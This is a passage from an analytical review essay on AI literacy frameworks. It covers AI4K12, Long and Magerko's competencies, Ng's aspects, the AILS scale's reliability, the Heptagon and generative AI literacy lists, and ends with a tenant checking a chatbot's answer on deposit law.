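Several of the competencies draw on AI4K12, an American initiative to write national guidelines for teaching AI from kindergarten to the end of high school. An association of AI researchers and one of computer science teachers launched it in May 2018. In *Envisioning AI for K-12* (2019), Touretzky, Gardner-McCune and colleagues based the guidelines on five "big ideas": computers perceive the world through sensors; they keep representations of it and reason with them; they learn from data; it is hard to make them interact comfortably with people; and AI can affect society for better or worse. Long and Magerko cite the initiative for six competencies, including those on sensors, representations and ethics.

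The five ideas are a way to organize AI for teaching. In a set of slides, Touretzky (2019) explained that five were enough to cover the field and few enough for teachers to manage, and that AI practitioners might divide the field differently.

The big ideas are divided into levels by age, unlike the seventeen competencies. For learning from data, the youngest pupils train a computer to recognise their faces. At about nine, they change a program so that it reacts to a particular object in front of the camera. In middle school they measure how well a trained system handles new examples, and in high school they train a neural network with an interactive tool. Long and Magerko advise designers to consider age, but they list the same competencies for children and adults.

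The fourth idea became outdated fastest. Touretzky and colleagues wanted pupils to learn that computers lacked the reasoning and conversational abilities "of even a child". They expected nine-year-olds to tell a chatbot from a human, and older pupils to write sentences that would confuse a program that analyses grammar. One example was "I pour syrup for pancakes from a bottle", which the program might take to mean that the pancakes come from the bottle. Current chatbots interpret that sentence correctly, and many adults would now fail to tell a chatbot from a human.

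An earlier classroom poster, AI4K12's *5 Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, includes the comparison with a child. Touretzky and Gardner-McCune (2023), in *revised "Five Big Ideas in AI" poster*, announced a new version in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The revised poster, AI4K12's *Five Big Ideas in Artificial Intelligence*, omits the comparison, and its fourth idea now credits large language models with helping to make natural interaction possible. At the time of the announcement the poster existed in sixteen languages, but only the English version had been corrected.

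### The list in 2026

The competencies about data have held up best. Chatbots learn from examples, as the bird program does, and their output still depends on what those examples contain. The competencies on representations, the steps of machine learning and ethical issues still apply too. The example of the car on the way to the airport is, if anything, better now that AI agents carry out instructions with real tools.

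The competency on general versus narrow AI is out of date. Long and Magerko describe narrow AI as intelligent within a particular domain, and general AI, which nobody had yet achieved, as rivalling human intelligence across several. A chatbot that translates a lease, repairs a spreadsheet formula and explains a blood test is not narrow, so the claim that all existing AI is narrow, true in 2020, is now false. The chatbot is arguably general by their description, though many people use the term for something more.

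The competency on AI's strengths and weaknesses is sensible, but its content has changed. Long and Magerko wrote that AI was good at finding patterns and doing repetitive work, while people were better at "most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer, and social interaction". Generative AI now writes, draws and composes on request, and applies what it learned in one subject to another. The best people may still be ahead in some creative work, but "most tasks" is no longer defensible. Long and Magerko did write "currently", though that word tends to be dropped when the sentence is turned into an exam question.

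In 2022, Hornberger and colleagues built a test on the seventeen competencies. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, gave a version of it to trainees on a US Navy robotics programme. One question was based on the premise that people are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, which AI systems now do at research level. Another was based on the idea that a person could identify a chatbot by using irony. Bogart and colleagues judged 17 of the 30 questions they had used to be esoteric, outdated or off topic, and removed them. They also dropped several of Long and Magerko's categories, including understanding intelligence, general versus narrow AI, sensors, and action and reaction, and added new ones such as matching AI tools to tasks and evaluating AI outputs. They were preparing people for jobs, though, and some of what they dropped may still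 matter to people as voters.

Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, defend the test by arguing that it covers fundamental concepts, such as how machine learning works, which should outlast particular products. The argument has some merit, since the data competencies have held up well. But they had already reworded 12 of the 30 questions to make them more "immune" to changes in technology, and the test was barely a year old when they used the new version.

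Other competencies need rewriting more than removing. Recognising AI mattered when AI was hidden in a few products. Now that so much software contains it, it is often more important to know whether a person or a machine made a particular photo, voice message or essay, which the competency doesn't cover. The programmability competency is right that AI systems can be programmed, but it can mislead a child into thinking that a programmer wrote a chatbot's replies line by line, when its behaviour comes largely from training.

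The competency on action and reaction may deserve more weight than it has been given. Bogart and colleagues dropped it as a topic for robotics specialists. According to Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* (2025), the full test covers fourteen of the seventeen competencies and has no questions on this one, on sensors or on imagining future AI. Long and Magerko had only physical action in mind, but an AI agent that deletes a file or sends an email in your name also acts on the world. Extending the competency to digital action would make it one of the most useful on the list.

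*Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) credits the 2020 definition with shifting attention to the people who use AI, but notes that most frameworks of that period say little about writing prompts, spotting false output and verifying answers. *The AI Literacy Heptagon* (2025) finds that definitions like this one often leave out knowledge of the law and the practical skill of integrating AI into one's work. The 2020 definition is broad enough to cover all of these, since checking a chatbot's answer is a way of evaluating AI. The seventeen competencies are much harder to adapt because they are more specific, just as software drills became outdated sooner than Gilster's loose idea of digital literacy.

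### A provisional list as a standard

Long and Magerko called their framework "the start of a conversation" and expected it to "shift, grow, and spark debate". They wrote that the competencies would probably need expanding as technologies and social norms changed. Some early readers also treated the framework as provisional. *Competency Model Approach to AI Literacy* (2021), for example, adopts the seventeen competencies as a "placeholder" and warns against treating them as the model for all research.

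The list has become close to a standard. While Hornberger and colleagues were using it to build their test, another group was independently using it to write a test for teachers, according to *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals*. Researchers needed something to build on, and this list was available, clear and short enough to use. But agreement between two tests based on the same list is little evidence that the list is right.

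A provisional list can work as a standard if somebody keeps revising it and users know which version they have. AI4K12 comes closer to this than the 2020 competencies do. It has published a second version of its poster and still labels its guidelines for each age group as drafts. The 2020 competencies are in a conference paper that isn't revised, so researchers who want to change them have to publish their own lists. Many have done so, and one of these lists has twelve competencies for generative AI alone.

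The five questions are safer to adopt than the competencies under them. A school could organise a course around what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how they perceive it, and look up the current answers each year. That is harder with an exam, which needs an answer key. One of the questions Bogart and colleagues quote from the 2022 test asks which of four fields is a subfield of AI: natural language processing, blockchain, the psychology of learning or bioinformatics. It corresponds to the competency on interdisciplinarity, and a question on the same topic remains in the ten-question short version. Its answer is still correct, but, as with the question about bytes in a megabyte, a person could get it right and still be unable to evaluate AI or work with it.

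## Definitions modelled on older literacies: Ng's four aspects and Wang's scale

Long and Magerko drew their list from documents about AI. Two other research groups started from models that teachers and psychologists already had. Davy Ng and colleagues organised AI literacy using a scheme for classifying learning goals, and Wang, Rau and Yuan wrote a questionnaire modelled on research into digital literacy. Each group divided AI literacy into four parts, and the two sets look similar.

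Davy Ng and Wan Ng are different researchers. Wan Ng divided digital literacy into technical, cognitive and social-emotional dimensions in 2012. A citation that gives only "Ng" can refer to either of them, and sometimes to another paper. In the article by Ranieri and colleagues, "Ng et al., 2021" refers to a paper by W. Ng, Lai and Wong, though most readers would take it for Davy Ng's.

### Eighteen articles or thirty

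Sources differ on whether Davy Ng's review covered 18 or 30 articles because there were two papers in 2021. The conference paper, *AI literacy* (Ng, Leung and colleagues, 2021), reviewed 18 peer-reviewed articles. The journal version, *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, covers 30, according to Ng's announcement on a mailing list of AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

The definition also changed between the two papers. In the conference paper the aspects are "know and understand", "use", "evaluate" and "ethical issues". In the journal version "use" became "use and apply", and "evaluate" became "evaluate and create", which made creating AI part of what an ordinary person should be able to do. It is unclear whether the extra articles prompted this or the group wanted a closer match with its model of learning. Anyone who quotes the four aspects should check which version they have.

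Thirty articles is a thin base for a definition, though there was little more to review at the time.

### Four aspects from a taxonomy of learning

The model is Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals into six kinds, from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A beginner at baking can list the ingredients of a loaf (knowledge) and explain why the dough has to rest (comprehension). An experienced baker can compare two recipes and explain why one is better (evaluation). A later revision turned the names into verbs and put "create" at the top, above "evaluate".

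*A conceptual analysis*, an article about generative AI in foreign-language writing, explains how the aspects follow from the taxonomy. For a gardener with an app that names plant diseases from photographs, knowing and understanding AI means knowing the app's basic functions and how to operate it. Using and applying AI means taking that knowledge into other situations, such as diagnosing a neighbour's tomatoes or a sick houseplant. Evaluating and creating AI involves harder kinds of thinking, such as predicting which plants the app will get wrong or designing a similar app. Ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, so the gardener might ask whether the app's maker also sells the fungicide the app recommends.

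Ng's group had to add ethics, which is not among the taxonomy's six levels. The other three aspects follow the levels closely, and the levels imply that people understand something before they use it, and use it before they judge it. People often do not follow this order with AI. Many use a chatbot every day with no idea how it produces an answer. A retired French teacher can spot a bad machine translation without knowing anything about machine translation, because she knows French. Judging what an AI system produces depends heavily on knowing the subject, and Ng's scheme does not include that knowledge.

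The pairing of "evaluate" with "create" is also doubtful. *MAILS – Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) tested 60 questions based on Ng's aspects on 300 German-speaking adults and found that creating AI was a separate construct from AI literacy. This makes sense, since a person can be good at spotting an app's mistakes without wanting or being able to build an app.

*A conceptual analysis* objects to the taxonomy for a different reason. Bloom's levels describe thinking and leave out social and cultural differences, although people learn and use any literacy among other people. For example, what counts as a good use of AI in an English essay depends on the class, the teacher and the country. The objection is fair for the three aspects taken from Bloom. The fourth, ethics, covers some of what they leave out, but only as a list of principles.

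The four aspects are linked more loosely to digital literacy than to Bloom. Davy Ng's group describes them as an adaptation of "classic literacies", and Memarian and Doleck read the paper as placing AI literacy alongside digital and information literacy. But the headings would suit almost any subject. Schools could ask pupils to know and understand chemistry, use and apply it, evaluate and create with it, and consider its ethics. So the four aspects are convenient for planning lessons, but they don't show whether AI literacy extends digital literacy or is something else.

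### The twelve statements of the AILS

Wang, Rau and Yuan (2023), in *Measuring user competence in using artificial intelligence*, wanted to measure AI literacy in ordinary users. They chose four constructs: awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. They wrote 65 statements to cover these and cut them to 31 after checking the content in three steps. They then collected two samples of survey answers, using one to reduce the 31 statements to 12 and the other to test whether the shortened scale was reliable and valid. Testing on a separate sample was sound practice, because statements picked for working well in one sample will always look good in that sample.

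The result is the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, or AILS, with three statements for each construct. People rate how far they agree with each one, usually from 1 to 7. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, quote one statement per factor, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on advice from AI, uses several others in almost the same words. Shortened, nine of the twelve come to this:

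| Factor | What the person claims | What a high rating can show |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | I can tell smart devices from other devices | Knows which products people call "smart" |
| Awareness | I can identify the AI technology in products I use | Has some idea where AI is at work, right or wrong |
| Usage | I can use AI skilfully in my daily work | Is used to the tools and feels at ease with them |
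| Usage | I can use AI to work more efficiently | Believes that AI saves time |
| Evaluation | I can judge an AI product's abilities and limits after using it for a while | Has formed an opinion of the product |
| Evaluation | I can choose the best AI product for a task | Knows more than one product |
| Ethics | I always follow ethical principles when using AI | Sees themselves as principled |
| Ethics | I am never alert to privacy and security (scored in reverse) | By disagreeing, claims to be careful, and has read the word "never" |
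| Ethics | I am always alert to the misuse of AI | Worries about misuse |

None of these statements can show that the person is right, since someone who confidently picks the wrong product for every task can still rate themselves 7 for choosing well. People who think hard about ethics may also be the most aware of their own lapses, so answering the ethics statements honestly can lower their scores.

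The scale also has no factor for knowing how AI works, so a person who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in an encyclopedia could get full marks. Memarian and Doleck's summary of the scale could mislead readers on this point, because it lists "ability to explain basic AI concepts" among the twelve items. None of the statements that researchers quote from the scale measures that ability.

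The word "smart" is also no longer a reliable sign of AI, since a "smart" light bulb may contain none and an ordinary-looking customer service page may run on it.

### How reliable the scale is, and what that means

Wang and colleagues' original study had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, as Wu and colleagues report. Later studies got higher figures. It helps to turn these into something easier to picture. If all the questions spread about equally widely, alpha depends only on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

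α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With twelve questions, an alpha of 0.83 means an average correlation between questions of about 0.29. Wu and colleagues gave the scale to 400 undergraduates at a university in southwest China and got an alpha of 0.90, which means an average correlation of about 0.43. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, which used a reworded version, reports an alpha of 0.938, or an average correlation of about 0.56. The AILS is supposed to measure four different things, and these differ less as the average correlation rises, although researchers usually treat a higher alpha as better.

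Wu and colleagues also give alphas for the separate factors: 0.83 for awareness, 0.77 for usage, 0.85 for evaluation and 0.80 for ethics. From these, the same formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two questions on the same factor, which leaves about 0.4 between questions on different factors. So the four parts show up in the answers, but they overlap a great deal. Some of the overlap may come from real ability, but confidence probably accounts for a good part of it, since AILS scores in the same survey had a correlation of 0.516 with a scale of AI self-efficacy, meaning a person's belief in their own ability to use AI.

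*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows what can go wrong with a single question. Its 121 participants rated themselves on eight statements, six of them worded like the AILS. One statement said that they are never alert to privacy and security when using AI. Its correlation with the sum of the other seven was only 0.19, and fifteen people (12%) strongly agreed with it. Some may have meant it, but researchers often see such answers to negative statements, because people skim past the "never". The research group understandably dropped the statement from the score, but this removed the only question on privacy.

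The remaining scores were high, averaging 5.17 out of 7, and only 38 of the 121 people scored below 5. If most people rate themselves well above the middle, the scale has little room to distinguish competent users from experts.

Wang and colleagues found that scores on the AILS are significantly related to digital literacy, attitude towards robots and daily AI use. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about AI literacy and digital literacy in the same people, but it is weaker than it may seem. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and in a sample of 400 a correlation of 0.1 is enough to meet that standard. The finding fits the idea that AI literacy extends digital literacy, but it would also fit if they were separate abilities that are both more common among people who are comfortable with technology. Some connection was also likely from the start, because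 the scale took its structure from digital literacy research.

### Rewording the questions for generative AI

Even so, the AILS was the most frequently used instrument in Jones's review of 39 studies that measured AI literacy in university students. Most of the studies relied on self-report, and few used objective tests. The scale's twelve statements take a couple of minutes to answer, which must be a large part of its appeal.

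Wang and colleagues wrote the scale before ChatGPT came out, and researchers have since reworded it in different ways. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* changes the statement about identifying AI to one about recognising it in "my educational applications and software". This narrows the statement to the student's own tools, so a student could score well on it and still not notice AI in a job application or a news feed.

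Su (2026), in *Generative AI technostress and learning engagement among Chinese university students*, went further and reworded the questionnaire to refer to generative AI. The survey covered 529 undergraduates who used tools such as Doubao, DeepSeek and ChatGPT in their studies. One statement became "I understand the basic functions, scope of application, and major limitations of generative AI." The nearest original statement is about judging a product after using it for a while. Su's version is about understanding a whole technology, which is arguably a better question, but the change makes the scores hard to compare with older ones. Two experts checked the new wording before the survey.

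Su's analysis also hides the four factors. To simplify the statistics, Su averaged the twelve answers into four parcels of three, putting statements 1, 5 and 9 into one parcel, 2, 6 and 10 into the next, and so on. If the statements run in the order of the factors, every parcel mixes three factors. In that case the parcels were bound to resemble one another, and the alpha of 0.882 gives little information about awareness or ethics on their own. Su does say that the study treats AI literacy as a single ability.

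*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* kept the old statements largely unchanged and added two questions, on how often the person uses generative AI and how familiar they are with its shortcomings. The second question fills a gap, but the first measures a habit, and counting it towards AI literacy lowers the score of anyone who has thought it over and decided to use chatbots rarely.

Findings from these versions don't always agree. Wu and colleagues expected AI literacy to protect students who are anxious about AI, but found that anxiety was more strongly associated with low confidence among students with high AILS scores. In Su's data, the link between stress over generative AI and poor adaptability was weaker among high scorers, as Su had expected. The two studies measured different outcomes with different wording, so both results may be right. Both surveyed students only once, so neither can show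 that AI literacy caused these differences.

### How the lists grew

Almatrafi, Johri and Lee (2024) reviewed work on AI literacy from 2019 to 2023 and arrived at six constructs, which *The AI Literacy Heptagon* lists as recognise, know and understand, use and apply, evaluate, create, and navigate ethically. These are close to Davy Ng's four aspects, with "evaluate" and "create" separated and "recognise" added. Recognising AI was already the first of Long and Magerko's competencies and is part of awareness in the AILS.

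*The AI Literacy Heptagon*, by Hackl, Müller and Sailer of the University of Passau, divides AI literacy for university students into seven dimensions. The lists correspond roughly as follows.

| | Davy Ng and colleagues (journal version) | AILS | Almatrafi and colleagues | Heptagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing AI | – | Awareness | Recognise | – |
| Knowing how it works | Know and understand | – | Know and understand | Technical knowledge and skills |
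| Using it | Use and apply | Usage | Use and apply | Application proficiency; integration skills |
| Judging it | Evaluate and create | Evaluation | Evaluate | Critical thinking |
| Making it | Evaluate and create | – | Create | Only at the highest level |
| Ethics and society | Ethical issues | Ethics | Navigate ethically | Ethical awareness; social impact; legal knowledge |

Most of the added categories come from dividing existing ones. The Heptagon splits using AI into being able to operate a tool and to fit it into the way one already works. A student who gets a decent summary from a chatbot has application proficiency. If she also learns that summaries help before a lecture but hurt before an exam, and changes her routine, she has integration skills. The Heptagon also splits ethics into ethics, effects on society, and law.

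Hackl and colleagues searched two databases for publications in English, mostly from 2021 to 2024. Two of them independently coded 27 sources for the abilities they mentioned. Application proficiency appeared in 26 sources, technical knowledge in 24, critical thinking in 23, ethical awareness in 20, integration skills in 18 and social impact in 11. Only 2 sources mentioned legal and regulatory knowledge, but Hackl and colleagues included it because laws such as the EU's AI Act were being introduced and they thought the literature did not yet reflect them.

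That decision is reasonable, and they explain it, but it means the seventh dimension rests on a judgement about the future, while the other six rest on varying degrees of agreement in the literature. Their argument for keeping law apart from ethics is good. A company can lawfully use a program that most people would find unfair, and a student can break copyright law with the best intentions. They also point out that older laws on data protection and copyright already apply to AI, and often restrict it more than AI-specific laws do.

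The Heptagon also uses Bloom's taxonomy. Davy Ng's scheme turned the taxonomy's levels into the parts of AI literacy, while Hackl and colleagues use them to grade each of the Heptagon's seven dimensions. A beginner remembers and understands, an intermediate student applies and analyses, and an expert evaluates and creates. This avoids suggesting that people must understand AI before they can use it. However, Hackl and colleagues say that every student needs to reach only beginner level in all seven dimensions. A beginner in application proficiency only "recognizes and describes basic AI applications", and solving practical problems with AI starts at the intermediate level. A student could therefore meet the basic standard without ever using AI, although Hackl and colleagues include applying it responsibly in their definition.

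The test of the framework involved only two programme directors, one in AI engineering and one in media education, who mapped their own curricula onto its seven dimensions. As expected, the engineering programme came out strong on technical knowledge and the media programme on ethics and social impact. The exercise shows that a programme director can fill in the diagram, but not that students have seven distinguishable abilities. Hackl and colleagues say clearly that they measured no students.

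They describe AI literacy and data literacy as both belonging to digital literacy, which makes AI literacy a subset of it. They also say that data literacy is a foundation for AI literacy, which makes it close to a prerequisite, and that AI literacy extends data literacy and media literacy with new content, such as how people interact with AI. These claims are compatible only if digital literacy is defined very broadly.

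### Seventy-two studies and Wan Ng's model

Memarian and Doleck started with 516 records, removed 73 duplicates and screened the rest, which left 72 studies. Following Wan Ng's model, they could code a study as cognitive, technical, social-emotional or any combination of these.

All 72 studies received at least one of the three codes. Cognitive was the most common, with 54 studies, and social-emotional had 19. Memarian and Doleck also report 54 technical studies, but this appears to be an error, because both their study-by-study table and their list of combinations have 19. With that correction, about a quarter of the studies are technical, not three quarters. Memarian and Doleck also write that the social-emotional side gets the least attention, but in their table it ties with the technical side.

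By a count from the list, 37 of the 72 studies are purely cognitive, 14 purely social-emotional and 3 purely technical. Only 2 are coded for all three dimensions, which Wan Ng thought full digital literacy needed.

Some of Memarian and Doleck's coding is hard to follow. They code Long and Magerko's 2020 paper as social-emotional only, although about half of its competencies concern how AI works. The 72 studies they reviewed include a commentary on marketing education from a 2023 conference. Two reviewers worked through all the studies and discussed their disagreements, but the review does not report how often they initially agreed.

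Memarian and Doleck sorted what didn't fit the model into five new themes, assigning one to each study: contextual factors such as culture or the teaching setting (11 studies), concepts (21), objectives (17), frameworks (12) and human factors such as motivation and confidence (11). They conclude that these themes capture AI literacy more fully than the digital literacy model alone. But most of the themes describe the research or the circumstances of learning, not what a person can know or do. Any study of teaching children to read also has a setting, an objective, a framework and pupils with more or less motivation, but that doesn't make motivation part of the definition of reading.

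The concepts theme is the exception. It includes possible new parts of the ability, such as knowing about machine learning, deciding which tasks to delegate to AI, and dealing with disinformation. But it also includes smart toys, game-based learning and future professions, which are not abilities. A list of only the abilities that don't fit Wan Ng's model would have been a much better test.

AI literacy's fit with the three categories is weak evidence that it extends digital literacy, because the categories are so wide. Driving also has a cognitive side (reading the road), a technical side (using the clutch) and a social-emotional side (staying calm with other road users), but it is not an extension of digital literacy. Memarian and Doleck start from the premise that AI literacy is an extension of digital literacy, yet later list reframing it as one among their contributions.

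### Arguments for a separate ability

Ranieri and colleagues take the opposite view, calling the move from digital literacy to AI literacy a "paradigm shift" and "not merely an extension". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, report that Kandlhofer's group in Graz also wanted to treat AI literacy as an independent concept. This is weak support, because Li and colleagues credit Long and Magerko with fifteen competencies instead of seventeen, so their summaries need checking, and Kandlhofer's own 2023 article presents the AI literacy scheme as a way to achieve digital literacy. *Serendipitous sparks*, a study of student creativity, separates AI literacy from information literacy because it deals with new problems that arise when people interact with AI, but doesn't argue the point at length.

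So the case rests mainly on the reasons that Ranieri and colleagues give. They argue that older digital tools respond to the same input in the same way, while AI systems work with probabilities. A spreadsheet formula that adds up one column correctly will add up the next one too, but a chatbot that answers one question correctly may get the next one wrong, and may answer the same question differently tomorrow. A user therefore has to keep checking, and has to decide which answers are worth the trouble. But Gilster was already writing about digital literacy for an internet full of unreliable pages, where one good page was no evidence that the next would be good. Someone who learned that lesson has less to learn about chatbots than the argument implies.

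Opacity is another reason, since even the developers often can't explain why a system gave a particular result. Most users can't explain how ordinary software works either, but this matters more when something goes wrong. If an ordinary program at a bank miscalculates a fee, an employee can find the faulty rule, but when a machine-learning model turns down a loan, there may be no rule to find. The customer needs to know that "the system decided" doesn't explain the refusal.

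Ranieri and colleagues also stress the effects of AI on society, citing work on automated decisions in public services that harm people who are already disadvantaged. The argument is stronger than they make it, because a person can need AI literacy without using a digital device, whereas digital literacy concerns what people do with such devices. A program may flag a housing benefit application as suspicious even if it was made on paper, and it would help applicants to know that such programs exist and make mistakes, and that they can ask a human to look again. Skill at searching or checking websites doesn't provide this knowledge. But computers scored people's credit long before machine learning was common, so this gap in digital literacy existed before AI widened it.

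Autonomy is the strongest of their reasons, and it has become stronger since they began their research in 2022. Their examples are mostly systems that find patterns and make decisions without human intervention, but AI agents now also carry out long tasks with real tools. A person who asks an agent to tidy up a shared folder has to decide what it may delete, say so clearly, notice when it has misunderstood, and know how to undo the damage. This is more like supervising a new employee than judging a web page, and neither Wan Ng's dimensions nor the AILS covers it in much detail.

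Even so, Ranieri and colleagues' framework looks like an extension. They built it on a 2009 model of digital competence that Ranieri co-wrote, which had technological, cognitive and ethical dimensions. The new framework has cognitive, operational, critical and ethical dimensions, which are close to Davy Ng's aspects and the factors of the AILS. It is based on three literature reviews and conversations with five researchers in AI education, and they acknowledge that it has had little testing in classrooms. They say it complements and "extends" existing frameworks such as DigComp, and they want schools to include AI literacy in existing subjects and teacher training rather than create a separate programme.

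## Generative AI literacy and its twelve competencies

When Long and Magerko wrote their definition, most people encountered AI that somebody else had set up, such as a news feed or a translation app. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone who could type a sentence could have a machine write a letter or a computer program, and its text read well whether or not it was true. A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to recognise than a friend's email in the spam folder. It might, for example, describe a court case that never happened, with convincing names and a date.

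Zhang and Magerko (2025), in *Generative AI Literacy*, argue that AI literacy guidelines like those of 2020 no longer cover enough because they mostly address systems that classify things or give predictable results. The guidelines don't mention that a system can make up facts on a large scale, lose track of a long conversation, or use a great deal of energy. Li and Zheng (2026), in *Generativism*, add a psychological concern. People tend to think they have understood something when it is easy to read, and chatbot text is very easy to read.

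*What is prompt literacy?* (2023), an early attempt to name the new ability, proposed a narrower literacy of writing precise prompts (instructions to an AI system), interpreting the output and refining the prompts. Its evidence came from 30 students of English as a foreign language, who repeatedly rewrote their prompts to make pictures of the cultural meanings of English words.

### The twelve competencies

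Later studies often start from a longer list in *Generative AI Literacy: Twelve Defining Competencies*, by Ravinithesh Annapureddy, Alessandro Fornaroli and Daniel Gatica-Perez, three researchers in Switzerland. They posted the paper in 2024, and a journal on digital government published it in February 2025. Their model is conceptual, based on reasoning about what people need rather than on tests of what people can do. They describe the competencies as a logical progression that begins with basic AI literacy, and offer them as a roadmap for individuals, teachers and governments.

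The table gives an example of each competency and compares it with the older definitions.

| Competency | For example, a person can | In older definitions of AI literacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI literacy | Explain that many AI systems learn from data | Yes, this is their whole subject |
| Knowledge of generative AI models | Say roughly how a chatbot composes a sentence | Partly, under machine learning in general |
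| Knowledge of capacities and limits | Expect a good cover letter but possibly an invented reference | Yes, as AI's strengths and weaknesses |
| Skill in using the tools | Get a usable summary of a long report | Yes |
| Detecting AI-generated content | Tell a generated portrait from a photograph | No |
| Assessing output | Find the wrong figure in a tidy table | Partly, but mostly as judging a product |
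| Prompting | Reword a request until the answer fits | Hardly |
| Programming and fine-tuning | Train an existing model further on a firm's own letters | Sometimes, as "creating" AI |
| Knowledge of contexts of use | Describe how people in their own job use the tools | Partly |
| Ethics | Decide whether to tell a client that AI drafted a report | Yes |
| Law | Check whether they may paste a customer's details into a chatbot | Rarely as a separate item |
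| Continuing to learn | Notice that a known weakness has gone | Rarely, though digital literacy lists include it |

Only detection and prompting are clearly new, since Long and Magerko's seventeen competencies from 2020 include neither. For assessing output, the emphasis has shifted from judging a product, as in the AILS, to judging each answer. The rest mostly apply older headings to a newer technology. Programming is the exception, since Long and Magerko had already argued that most people will never need it.

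In *AI Academy*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Notre Dame turned the list into a survey for 25 university instructors taking a five-session course on generative AI. They left out basic AI literacy because they assumed that instructors with basic digital skills already had it. But one participant wrote during the course that this was the first time they had understood what "generative AI" meant. The instructors then had the programming items removed as irrelevant to their teaching.

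After the course, the instructors rated themselves higher on prompting, assessing output, ethics and several other competencies. Their ratings for detecting AI-made content and knowing what AI can and can't do did not rise significantly. One of the course's organisers suggested that participants had become more aware of how much they still had to learn. This is plausible, and it is also a reason to distrust self-ratings. Only 16 of the 25 completed the second survey, so the gains may partly reflect who responded. The group was also too small to rule out a modest improvement in detection.

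Matsuda, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Ourselves Through Others*, used the twelve competencies to analyse a contest in which nine Japanese school pupils spent six months designing AI characters that debated one another. They say the contest covered the competencies comprehensively, but they saw no direct evidence of four: programming, contexts of use, ethics and law. The pupils also took 20 questions from *GLAT* (2024), a test of generative AI literacy, and did significantly better than twelve non-participants on one question. With 20 questions and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

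In an interview, one pupil said that hearing an AI character argue had made him notice how often he spoke impulsively and without much logic. Based on the interviews, Matsuda and colleagues propose a further competency, "Reflecting with AI", which means using AI to re-examine your own thinking. The idea is appealing, but the evidence comes from nine pupils, all of whom had built the character they were learning from.

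### A rival list, also of twelve

Zhang and Magerko also list twelve items, which they call guidelines and sort into four groups: choosing and prompting a tool, understanding the interaction, understanding the output, and understanding the technology and its effects at a high level. The two papers share a main title, and readers confuse them. Matsuda and colleagues, for example, attribute four of Zhang and Magerko's numbered guidelines to Annapureddy and colleagues.

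Zhang and Magerko did a scoping study, as in 2020. A search for terms such as "generative AI literacy" found little, so they added broader ones, including "ChatGPT" and "use wisely", and followed up references. Zhang sorted the material under draft guidelines, consulting Magerko, until new sources added nothing new. Of the final 100 sources, 45 were grey literature such as university library guides. Each guideline had to be essential for users without a technical background and help them use generative AI more effectively, ethically and responsibly.

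Oddly, they define generative AI literacy as a set of guidelines for designing lessons, rather than as something a learner has. The content is more useful than the definition and differs from the Swiss list in four main ways.

Zhang and Magerko mostly leave out how generative AI works, because they doubt that this knowledge makes anyone better at using it. This is a big change from Magerko's 2020 list. They may be right about everyday use, but a citizen voting on AI policy needs to know things that don't help with writing prompts. One of their guidelines is also that learners should understand how a model "knows" things differently from a person, which is hard to teach without some account of how models learn.

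Their list starts with deciding whether to use generative AI at all, which is not a separate competency in the Swiss list. They warn against relying on chatbots for company, citing cases in which teenagers and adults came to serious harm. They also replace detecting AI-made content with being aware that it exists.

Other competing frameworks are shorter. AACE's *GenAI Literacy* describes a framework by Aras Bozkurt with three parts: knowing what AI is, how to use it, and why to use it responsibly. Li and Zheng start from the Swiss list and focus on four capacities: writing prompts, judging the answers, staying critical when an answer sounds confident, and combining answers with what you already know.

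The last of these addresses a problem that a list of user skills can miss. Students can use a tool effectively to get correct answers and still learn less. Li and Zheng cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high school students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse than the other students in a later exam without the chatbot.

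### A tenant asks about the law

Suppose a tenant in Glasgow moves out of a flat, and the landlord keeps £400 of the deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The tenant asks a chatbot whether this is allowed.

The tenant first has to decide whether to ask a chatbot at all. Zhang and Magerko recommend a UNESCO flow chart that classes ChatGPT as unsafe to use when accuracy is critical and the user can't verify the answer. Applied strictly, this rule excludes the people who most need help, because a tenant who could easily verify housing law would have little need to ask. A better rule for this tenant is to ask the chatbot but check its answer before relying on it in a letter to the landlord.

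Next, the tenant needs knowledge of the chatbot's limits, because it may describe the rules for England, which differ from those for Scotland, or cite a ruling that doesn't exist. Zhang and Magerko mention bogus case law among ChatGPT's known failures. In the prompt, the tenant should say that the flat is in Scotland, when the tenancy began and whether there was an inventory at the start, and ask for the name of the rule. The tenant should leave out names and the address, which is part of both prompting and privacy. To assess the output, the tenant should look up the named rule on an official website, and perhaps call an advice centre.

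The landlord then sends a photograph of the stain, which could be AI-generated, and the tenant probably can't tell. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on fake legal evidence, cites research in which people were much worse at spotting pictures from more advanced models. The tenant would do better to ask for the original file and the inventory from the start of the tenancy than to zoom in and look for odd shadows.

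A person who is digitally literate in Wan Ng's sense would already have much of this, including checking an official website and leaving out personal details. But many people who consider themselves digitally literate lack the habit of checking. Li and Zheng cite research in which even highly educated adults often judged unfamiliar websites badly unless they used lateral reading, which means leaving a page to look it up in other sources. Zhang and Magerko suggest lateral reading as one way to check a chatbot's answer.

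With digital literacy alone, the tenant would not know that a precise citation from a chatbot is weak evidence that the source exists. Few people take the trouble to invent a court case and put it on the web, but a chatbot can easily make one up. The tenant would also not know that the answer depends on facts left out of the question, or that looking up the rule is better than asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

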